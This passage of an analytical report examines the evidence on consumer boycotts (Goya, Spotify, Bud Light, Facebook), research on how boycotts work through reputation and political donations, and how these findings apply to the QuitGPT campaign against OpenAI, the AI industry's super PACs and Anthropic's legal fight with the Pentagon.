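The best-known evidence that boycotts fade comes from the 2020 boycott of Goya, a Latin food company. In July of that year its chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump at the White House. Prominent Latino figures called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy Goya products. News outlets ran more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the buycott.

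*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022), by the marketing researchers Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, used purchase records from the research firm Numerator for 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020. After adjusting for seasons, holidays, prices and the pandemic's effect on grocery shopping, it found that Goya's sales had risen by 22 percent, but the increase was gone within three weeks. In heavily Republican counties, sales rose by 56.4 percent, and many of the buyers were new to the brand. Latino households, Goya's core customers, did not buy less.

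Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) suggests two reasons the Goya boycott was limited. Only the 7 percent of American households that bought Goya regularly could effectively boycott it, while any shopper could join the buycott. Some Goya products, such as its Adobo seasoning, also had no close substitute. Neither point helps OpenAI much, since ChatGPT has a huge number of users and close rivals.

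The study measured the combined effect of everything that happened that month, so it cannot show that the boycott alone had no effect. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in a *Comment* on the study, pointed out that Trump and his daughter Ivanka had posed with Goya products, which may have worked like a celebrity advertisement. Unanue had also announced a large food donation at the same event. Sales rose by 9.2 percent even in heavily Democratic counties, which is hard to explain by political support alone. SciTechDaily reported a modest boycott effect in those counties that lasted up to eight weeks. Bronnenberg and Dubé also questioned whether sales were the right measure, since Goya's board censured Unanue less than six months later.

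The boycott of Spotify is a closer match to QuitGPT because Spotify sells monthly subscriptions and its customers have several alternatives. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young pulled his songs from the service over Covid-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, and calls to cancel spread on Twitter. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) obtained card payment data on 1.56 million Americans for their *Rejoinder* to the comments on the Goya study. They compared the number of paying subscribers in the eight weeks after the boycott began with the earlier trend and found no detectable drop. Talk of the boycott on Twitter died out within two weeks.

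Liaukonytė and colleagues suggested that personalized playlists made people reluctant to leave Spotify. ChatGPT's saved conversations may have the same effect on some users. The payment data excluded users of Spotify's free version, so the study could not rule out that many of them stopped listening. Still, calls to cancel Spotify filled Twitter without changing the number of paying subscribers, which is a good reason to be careful about treating hashtags and signature counts as evidence about QuitGPT.

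### Why Bud Light's losses lasted

The skeptics would be right about duration if every boycott were as short-lived as Goya's. *Vanishing Boycott Impetus* (Lasarov, Hoffmann and Orth, 2021) gives a plausible explanation of why many are. People join while they are angry. As news coverage moves on and their anger cools, they give more weight to what they are giving up and whether the boycott is working, and some start buying again. The paper cites an earlier study of a boycott that had ended after eight months, with sales back at their old level.

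In the conservative boycott of Bud Light in 2023, by contrast, the loss of sales grew over time. The Goya researchers, again using Numerator's data, reported in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024) that sales were down by 28 percent in the first three months and by 32 percent in the last quarter of the year. A separate study by the economist Aljoscha Janssen, summarized in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), followed 585 households that had regularly bought the beer. They cut their Bud Light purchases by 34 to 37 percent and replaced about half of the missing volume with other beer. By July 2024 Bud Light, once the best-selling beer in the United States, had dropped to third place, according to Morris (2024) in *Bud Light, the former king of beer sales, has slipped to third*.

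Bud Light differed from Goya in three ways. Drinkers could switch to Coors Light or Miller Light and barely taste the difference, so they had little to miss once their anger cooled. Its customers were spread fairly evenly across Republican and Democratic areas, so many of them might take offense. People also often drink beer in front of others, while other people rarely see which brand of beans a family buys. Among people who drank Bud Light before the controversy, social drinkers were more likely to have stopped than those who mostly drank in private.

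As Bud Light's sales fell, retailers gave it less shelf space and bars removed its taps, so even people with no interest in the boycott bought less of it. Sales in Democratic counties therefore kept falling, and the gap between them and Republican counties narrowed.

ChatGPT is easy to replace, like Bud Light, and most people use it in private, as they do Goya's beans. It has no shelf space for retailers to cut, although a rival's rise in the app store rankings may have some of the same effect by showing another chatbot to people who were not looking for one. The comparison suggests that QuitGPT's participants may well stay away, but it gives no reason to think there will be enough of them.

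Bud Light is an extreme case, but smaller effects can last too. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2024) examined 117 times that companies took a stand on a divisive social issue, using data from a payment card company that covers about a fifth of US consumption. It inferred people's views from their donations to political groups and charities. In the month after a widely noticed stand, donors who opposed it spent 11 percent less at the company and donors who agreed spent 19 percent more. Both effects shrank over time but were still present a year later. This is the best evidence against the claim that political shopping always fades in weeks, because it covers many companies and tracks individual spending. It also supports the skeptics' view that boycotts are too small, since supporters' extra spending outweighed what opponents withheld and the companies' revenue rose on average.

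### DeleteFacebook in 2018

People have threatened to leave Facebook more often than any other technology company. On March 17, 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. A personality quiz app had collected the data, mostly about people who had never used the app but had friends who did.

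The hashtag #DeleteFacebook spread within days. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014, wrote that it was time to delete Facebook. Elon Musk took down the Facebook pages of Tesla and SpaceX. The campaign had no central organizer and no agreed demand, so nobody could say what would bring people back.

Facebook's share price fell almost 7 percent on the first trading day after the reports, but its users stayed. It had 1.40 billion daily users worldwide at the end of 2017 and 1.47 billion in the second quarter of 2018, the first full quarter after the scandal. In the United States and Canada, where it earned the most per person, daily users rose from 184 million to 185 million. Revenue for 2018 rose 37 percent to $55.8 billion.

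Facebook's growth did slow. In July the company warned investors that the slowdown would continue, and its shares fell 19 percent in a day. It blamed exchange rates, new formats that carried fewer ads, and the wider privacy choices it was giving users. Those privacy choices were partly a result of the scandal, but a new European privacy law had also taken effect in May. Facebook lost about three million daily users in Europe that quarter, which it attributed to the law.

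Facebook also changed its rules. Four days after the first reports, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that apps would lose access to a person's data if that person hadn't used them for three months, and would receive less information when someone signed in. The company later stopped letting advertisers target people with data bought from outside brokers. These rules substantially changed practices that had angered people, but it is hard to credit them to users leaving, since the departures barely showed in the user numbers. Facebook was also under pressure from the government, with Zuckerberg facing questions in Congress that April and the Federal Trade Commission having opened an investigation that ended in a $5 billion fine.

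### Protesting without leaving

User counts can understate a protest because many people who object to a company change how they use its products instead of quitting. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in May and June 2018, 26 percent of adult Facebook users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 42 percent had taken a break of several weeks or more. These people can still be counted as users if they log in through a browser or return after their break.

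*How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "protest users" for people who stop or change their use of a product because of the company's values or actions. In a 2019 survey of 398 American internet users, 30 percent said they were protesting at least one of five companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft). The figure was 9 percent in a 2017 survey, but part of the increase may be because the earlier survey asked about stopping or using a product "much less," while the later one asked about stopping or changing use in any way.

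Facebook was the most common target. Of the 73 people protesting it in 2019, 37 were still using it. Sixteen of those 37 used ad blockers, and others used private browsing or tools that block tracking across the web. Facebook counts these people as daily users in its reports, but an ad blocker reduces the revenue a user brings in. The most common difficulty for people already protesting was losing touch with others. For people who were interested in protesting a company but had not started, it was the lack of an alternative.

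Disagreement with a company's political stance was the second most common reason for protesting in 2017, but by 2019 it had fallen well behind privacy and companies' profiting from user data. This suggests that a campaign about donations could struggle to attract support, though both surveys were small.

The nearest ChatGPT equivalent to using Facebook with an ad blocker is canceling the paid plan and keeping the free one. OpenAI then loses $20 a month but keeps the user. Weekly user counts would not show this protest, and counting every canceled subscription as a departure would include people who still use ChatGPT.

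### The advertisers' pause of 2020

Most people pay Facebook nothing, so the organizers of the next large campaign appealed to its advertisers. On June 17, 2020, the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color of Change and other civil rights and advocacy groups launched Stop Hate for Profit, asking companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July. Three weeks earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, and Facebook had left up a post in which Trump wrote of the protests that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts."

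More than 1,000 companies joined the advertising boycott of Facebook, including Verizon, Ford and Unilever. Their participation reduced the collective action problem, since a single marketing director could withdraw millions of dollars and get good publicity for it. On June 26, the day Unilever announced its pause, Facebook's shares fell by more than 8 percent, and the company lost about $56 billion in market value.

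The lost revenue was much smaller. Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, most of them small businesses that depended on it to find customers. Its 100 largest advertisers brought in 16 percent of revenue in the second quarter. If all 100 had left for all of July, Facebook would have lost about $1 billion, or 1.2 percent of its revenue that year, but many of them never joined. Facebook reported that its advertising revenue in the first three weeks of July was about 10 percent higher than a year earlier, the same growth rate as in the previous quarter.

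| Quarter | Daily users worldwide | Daily users, US and Canada | Revenue | Revenue growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 1.73 billion | 195 million | $17.7 billion | 18% |
| April–June 2020 | 1.79 billion | 198 million | $18.7 billion | 11% |
| July–September 2020 (pause in July) | 1.82 billion | 196 million | $21.5 billion | 22% |
| October–December 2020 | 1.84 billion | 195 million | $28.1 billion | 33% |

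The pandemic distorts all these numbers. It cut advertising in the spring and then drove shopping online, so revenue might have grown faster without the pause. But the loss was too small to worry Facebook. Zuckerberg told employees that "all these advertisers will be back on the platform soon enough," and most of them returned.

The campaign had ten demands, including a senior executive for civil rights, independent audits of hate speech, and the removal of groups devoted to white supremacy or Holocaust denial. On June 26 Zuckerberg announced a wider ban on hateful claims in advertisements and labels for rule-breaking posts that Facebook left up as newsworthy. The organizers met him on July 7 and said afterward that he had offered almost nothing. But over the following months Facebook removed many militia groups, banned Holocaust denial in October, and hired a vice president for civil rights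 the next January.

By the definition used here, those were partial concessions, and Facebook made them after losing hardly any money. It was also under other pressure to make them. On June 1 employees had staged a virtual walkout over Trump's post, on July 8 civil rights auditors hired by Facebook published a harsh report, and an election was coming. Some of the gains were temporary. In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced an end to its fact-checking program in the United States.

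## The case that boycotts work through reputation, not sales

Facebook's concessions in 2020 are hard to explain if companies respond only to lost revenue, because the advertisers' pause cost it so little. Researchers who study organizations argue that a boycott's main effect is to put a company in the news for something people disapprove of. Managers then worry about what employees, investors, suppliers and regulators will think, and may give in while customers are still buying.

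Brayden King, who studies social movements and companies at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, thinks boycotts began to work through reputation fairly recently. According to the school, he believes the boycotts of the civil rights movement brought change because they directly hurt businesses' profits. Companies have since come to depend more on their image, which has made bad publicity more damaging. If he is right, the Montgomery bus boycott is a poor guide to how a boycott of OpenAI would work.

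### Which companies gave in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts of US companies that newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. Sales also mattered, in that companies were more likely to concede if their sales were already falling before the boycott began.

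About 28 percent of the companies in King's study conceded. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) found 23 percent in a similar sample, and a 1985 study by the psychologist Monroe Friedman found 26 percent. McDonnell and Werner, following King, counted a concession when a company publicly accepted the boycotters' demands. A promise was enough, so the share of companies that changed their conduct may be lower.

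A typical success came in May 2001, when Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called for a boycott of Toyota. The company had run an ad showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the ad and said it would increase its spending on minority businesses by 35 percent. Lost sales probably don't explain this response, since few people buy a car in any given month.

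But a company worried about its image can also improve that image without changing its conduct. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows the group considered indecent. Two months later Burger King responded with newspaper advertisements in which it declared its support for "traditional American values on television" but made no concession.

### Share prices and news coverage

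A later study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), looked at how investors and reporters react to boycotts. King collected 133 boycotts from five national newspapers, again from 1990 to 2005. They had 189 corporate targets, and he had usable data for 177. For each of these, he estimated how the share price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, on the day activists announced the boycott and the day after. He then compared this with how the price actually moved.

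On average, the shares fell by a little under half a percent more than expected. For a company worth $100 billion, that is nearly $500 million. Larger companies lost more. Companies with ample cash and those that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies lost less. Features of the boycott itself, such as the size of the group behind it or celebrity support, made no detectable difference to investors.

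After the first reports, boycotts by large organizations received more than ten times as much further coverage as those by informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled the amount. When a new article appeared, the target's stock did about 0.6 percentage points worse for each earlier article. A boycott that investors had first ignored could therefore hurt the share price if it stayed in the news. Few boycotts did, since the average target got less than one further article.

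OpenAI had no public share price to fall, but bad publicity could still hurt it. QuitGPT began as an informal group, the kind that received the least coverage in King's data, though it had celebrity supporters and held demonstrations. The comparison is rough because King counted only articles in five newspapers and would have missed an Instagram post with 20 million views.

### Why politicians avoid boycotted companies

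Companies also need a good reputation in Washington. In *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell and Werner (2016) examined whether politicians distance themselves from companies that activists boycott. They reasoned that a politician who takes money from a disgraced company gives opponents something to attack, a danger they called "associative risk." When federal regulators accused Goldman Sachs of deceiving investors, for example, opponents pressed politicians who had taken the bank's donations to return them. A disgraced company can lose influence even if its sales don't fall.

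Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner, who teach at business schools, studied boycotts that six large newspapers reported between 1990 and 2007. They matched each of the 203 targets for which they had full data with a company that nobody had boycotted, from the same industry and with a similar size and reputation. Then they compared the two groups' relations with politicians in the quarter before the boycott and the quarter after it. If relations worsened only for the boycotted companies, the boycott was a plausible cause.

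One measure was the share of donations from corporate political action committees that politicians returned. These committees collect money from a company's executives, employees and shareholders, and could give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. *Blacklisted Benefactors*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the returned share rose by 1.6 percentage points after a boycott, to about double its usual level. The committees also gave about 1.6 percent less. Both effects are small, and politicians still kept about 97 percent of the money after a boycott.

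The published study also found that Congress invited boycotted companies to testify at fewer hearings and that the government awarded them fewer contracts. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, that the lost contracts were worth roughly $167 million in a single quarter. That is far more than any company could lose in returned donations, though contracts vary so much in size that a few large ones could greatly affect the estimate.

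In the earlier version, McDonnell and Werner also divided the boycotts into groups to see when politicians returned more money.

| Group with an increase | Increase in share returned (percentage points) | Group with no detectable increase |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott covered in two or more articles | 3.4 | Boycott covered in one article |
| Company not on *Fortune*'s admired list | 2.9 | Company on the list |
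| Issue the public named as a major national problem | 2.1 | Other issues |
| Company that did not publicize good works afterward | 2.1 | Company that did |
| Boycott aimed at a parent company | 2.0 | Boycott aimed at a subsidiary |
| Company in an unregulated industry | 1.8 | Company in a regulated industry |

The differences within each row are less certain than they look, because McDonnell and Werner compared each group with the matched companies rather than with the other group in its row. Still, the importance of news coverage fits King's results.

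Conceding did not seem to help companies. If anything, politicians returned more money to those that conceded, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. McDonnell and Werner suggested that a concession may confirm the activists' accusations. If so, a company that mainly wants to protect its standing in Washington may do better to advertise its charitable work, as Burger King advertised its values, than to concede. This is a serious problem for the reputation argument, because fear of bad publicity can make a company respond but also make it avoid an open concession.

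The study may also attribute the effects of scandals to boycotts. Activists often boycott a company because it has done something that would embarrass politicians anyway. The matched companies were similar in industry, size and reputation, but most had probably not had a recent scandal. Some politicians might have returned the money even if nobody had called for a boycott.

The findings apply only partly to OpenAI. OpenAI has no employee-funded political committee, so politicians have no such donations to return. It does have government contracts, but the Trump administration controls many of the federal ones, and its officials have little reason to be embarrassed by QuitGPT's main complaint, that OpenAI's leaders are too close to Trump. McDonnell also said the effect on donations came mostly from Democrats.

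Hardly any of the boycotts in these studies resembled QuitGPT. Only one of the 213 that McDonnell and Werner found was directly about a company's political activity. King's sample includes a 1994 boycott of Chevron by Latino activists over the company's donations to a politician who wanted to bar undocumented immigrants from state health services. McDonnell and Werner reasonably expected a boycott aimed at political spending to have a much larger effect than the ones they measured, but they had almost no cases to test this on.

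### What newspaper samples leave out

All of these studies left out boycotts that newspapers ignored. King and McDonnell and Werner had a good reason for this, since investors and politicians are unlikely to react to a boycott they have never heard of. But the concession rate of about one in four therefore applies only to boycotts that had already made the news. Someone starting a new boycott faces worse odds, because most boycotts may never receive coverage.

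Newspapers also prefer famous companies and colorful disputes. Reporters may write more about a boycott because it seems to be winning, in which case coverage and concessions would be correlated even if the coverage had no effect on companies. In his 2011 study, King counted only articles published before a company conceded. This excluded stories about the concession itself, but not stories by reporters who expected one.

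The data are also old, ending in 2007, before most people used social media, and they cover only publicly traded companies. Activists can now start a boycott with a single post, and many more of them compete for attention. In comments published by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King wondered whether activism against companies was becoming "diluted" and said that a targeted company might do better to wait. Werner similarly said in Brooks's *Q&A*, an interview for his university, that each boycott is less likely to get national coverage as the number of boycotts grows.

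### Moving political money out of sight

Even when a boycott makes a company's donations unwelcome, the company may spend the money another way. McDonnell and Werner, in *Into the Dark*, found that after a boycott, donations from company committees fell while chief executives' personal donations and the company's spending on lobbying rose. Werner told Brooks that donations from the executives' relatives followed a similar pattern. Personal donations are public, but voters are less likely to connect them with the company. Lobbying reports at the time did not have to name the politicians a company had lobbied.

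Shanor, McDonnell and Werner (2021), in *Corporate Political Power*, found the same tendency more generally. The worse a company's reputation, the more it relied on political activity that outsiders could not easily trace. Both papers extend the 2016 study's findings, but they share authors with it and so are not independent replications.

The Brockmans were already making personal donations in much this way before QuitGPT began, so the boycott cannot have caused the arrangement. But the arrangement makes the campaign harder to win, because OpenAI can say that the money was not its own.

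### Bleeding the Future

In their second campaign, Bleeding the Future, QuitGPT's organizers tried to make the AI industry's political money an embarrassment. The campaign asks politicians to reject Leading the Future (LTF), the industry's largest super PAC network. QuitGPT wrote on the campaign's site that there was "no higher priority than making LTF toxic," which is very close to McDonnell and Werner's idea of associative risk. In its Action Network sign-up form, *No AI money in politics*, the campaign also asks politicians to condemn the super PAC publicly. A tracker on its site lets voters look up their own representatives.

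More than 50 groups were behind the pledge, including Indivisible, a national network of progressive activists, and End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics. King's results suggest this was a sensible change from QuitGPT's beginnings, because established organizations got their boycotts far more coverage than informal groups did.

The pledge's signers included Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, and the candidates Tom Perriello in Virginia and Angela Gonzales-Torres in California. All five are Democrats, which fits McDonnell's finding about who returns donations. Some of them gave up little by signing. Markey, for example, has written bills to regulate AI, and Leading the Future was never likely to spend money to support him.

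The pledge matters more for politicians the super PAC wants to help, and some groups had already appealed to them. In April, Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published a letter urging five House Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's support: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam.

In May, the super PAC Leading the Future endorsed three more House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. All three had said that AI needs regulation. Hoyle distanced herself from the endorsement but quickly reversed herself, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. Her first reaction suggests that the super PAC's support was already a liability for some Democrats, though her reversal suggests that they did not want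 to offend the group.

### How to refuse money that never arrives

A candidate cannot return a super PAC's money because the super PAC never gives the candidate any. It buys its own advertisements, and the law bars it from coordinating them with the campaign. A candidate can reject its endorsement, ask it to stop advertising and criticize it in public, but the super PAC can keep advertising.

Voters may not recognize the advertisements, because many come from groups with other names. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big, two smaller super PACs in the same network, and to Build American AI, a nonprofit. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the ad did not explicitly mention AI and praised Gober's support for technology investment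 to "defeat China." Build American AI is even harder to track, since it does not have to name its donors and can run ads about a candidate's record on AI as long as they do not tell people how to vote.

A candidate could therefore take credit for signing the pledge and still benefit from the super PAC's ads. But signing can also be risky, because the super PAC may help an opponent. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favors regulation, together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

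By the fall, the industry's committees seemed to have become more careful. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the Intercept analysis, reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, and its network reported $34 million in cash. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleged broke disclosure rules.

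This is roughly what McDonnell and Werner's work would predict: donors who expect politicians to shun them spend less openly and use channels that are harder to trace. But there are other explanations. In districts that one party dominates, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so it makes sense to spend early. Brockman's reported decision not to send his remaining $25 million may also have made the super PAC more careful with its cash. The backlash was also much bigger than one campaign, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Bleeding the Future.

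### The November elections

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, and so did the candidate they backed most heavily in the general election, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," though as a rival it had an interest in describing them that way.

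White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI industries' results together. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve competitive races in which the two industries' super PACs had spent money, and the industries' side had lost nine. Across the twelve races, the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

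The cryptocurrency industry accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent on the midterms. It spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio, where it failed to stop Sherrod Brown. The totals therefore show that technology companies spent heavily on close races and lost, but they are weak evidence about Leading the Future.

A super PAC's overall win rate is even less informative. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explained that Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, could claim to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races because it had spent small sums on many candidates who were going to win anyway. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. QuitGPT's organizers say that Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's tactics, so a high win rate would not show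 that its support was welcome.

The losses also don't show that the industry's support hurt the candidates it backed. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centers helped them in important races. Many of the Republicans the industry backed might have lost that year even without its money. Measuring the effect of that money would require comparing them with Republicans in similar districts whom the industry did not support. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had noted that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

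The change of control may matter more to the campaign than any single result. To get the national rules it wants, Leading the Future now needs Democratic leaders to bring a bill to a vote. If Democrats are the politicians most worried about being seen with an unpopular donor, the pledge puts pressure on the people whose help the super PAC needs most. But a member of Congress can refuse the super PAC's support and still vote for its bill.

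## The case that governments and rivals outweigh customers

Politicians in office can buy AI companies' products, write the rules they work under or shut them out of federal business. Some people think this makes customers a minor concern. A boycott removes only the subscriptions of those who join it, while a single official can quickly cancel a contract and scare off other buyers. And if a company gave up government work to keep its customers, a rival could take that work.

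A commenter on Prof G Media's site doubted that consumers would be the dominant force, and suggested that OpenAI may have signed with the Pentagon because a company becomes nearly impossible to regulate once the state depends on it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's executives reasoned this way, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows what the government can do to a company that refuses it.

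### What Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out the facts both sides accepted. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding that they should. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those two limits were in force.

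In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not been written to address the new kinds of surveillance AI made possible. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so other suppliers would face the same demand.

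Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implies that the Pentagon needs Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

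At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to replace it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

Lin called this last order a "secondary boycott," a refusal to deal with anyone who deals with the target. QuitGPT could only ask people to leave ChatGPT, while Hegseth could threaten companies with the loss of their military contracts if they kept using Claude. Agencies began cutting off access to Claude the same day.

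### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9. The results so far conflict.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and a designation under a 2010 procurement law | A designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
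| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures for the time being | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the measures were unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by 2–1 |
| Whether the government retaliated for Anthropic's speech | Yes | No |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The Pentagon had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was becoming "increasingly hostile" through the press. Congress wrote the 2010 law to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Once the Pentagon has a Claude model on its systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see how the military uses it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people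 cannot fully inspect.

The judges in Washington were more willing to trust Hegseth. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, two of the three, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether a court could second-guess him. In September, Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

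Katsas's point about design is a partial answer to Lin's point about access, because a company that has no access to a model after delivery could still train it beforehand to refuse certain tasks. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and Lin saw no explanation of why those tests would miss such a change. The worry also applies to every company that trains models for the military, so it does not explain why Hegseth singled out Anthropic.

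The result late in the year was a partial ban. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defense work, but Lin had blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By September 11, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

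Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's decision as well.

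The courts can limit how the government punishes a company, but even a complete victory would not make the Pentagon buy Claude again. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her earlier injunction had let it move to other companies.

### What the government took and what customers gave

Claude gained many new users in March. The table compares what the buycott of Anthropic might have brought in with what the government took or threatened to take.

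| Gain or loss | Amount per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Pentagon agreement | Up to $100 million | Half the maximum value of a two-year agreement |
| Wider loss that Anthropic feared in 2026 | At least $2 billion | Its forecast of "multiple billions" if all the measures took effect |
| 200,000 new subscribers | $48 million | The cancellations QuitGPT's organizers said they had directly caused |
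| 1.5 million new subscribers | $360 million | The higher count on QuitGPT's website in March |

Both subscriber figures assume that everyone who canceled ChatGPT then paid $20 a month for Claude, which is certainly too generous. Even so, the lower figure covers less than half of the Pentagon agreement's maximum value. To make up $2 billion, Anthropic would have needed more than eight million new subscribers paying for a full year.

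However, the $2 billion is a loss Anthropic feared, and nobody has published a measured figure. Lin blocked the measures after four weeks, before they had their full effect. Reuters reported that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but Anthropic was suing over those losses and had a reason to emphasize them. In April, the appeals court judges had described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

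Lin described smaller, more specific effects. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed. These inquiries matter because a large business can be worth thousands of individual subscribers. Some businesses may also have chosen Claude because of Anthropic's stand, but no public data shows how many.

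The comparison therefore suggests that the government can threaten an AI company with much larger losses than a boycott can. The government can also act against boycotters, as federal regulators did after advertisers avoided X.

But the threat did not change Anthropic's position. The company knew the consequences of refusing and refused anyway, so at least one company was willing to give up government favor. Customers do not seem to have been the reason. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and it had defended them in private emails since December, before QuitGPT existed.

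The government also found it hard to do without the company. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum against Anthropic emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said they were "very close." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Agencies wanted Anthropic's model, which gave the company more bargaining power than it would have had if its product were easy to replace.

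This applies to some of QuitGPT's demands on OpenAI more than to others. An executive could stop donating without breaking any contract, although the president might still take offense. But the two conditions on military use that the organizers added in May cover the same uses that Anthropic refused, so they asked OpenAI to risk the punishment Anthropic had just received.

### When a rival takes the contract

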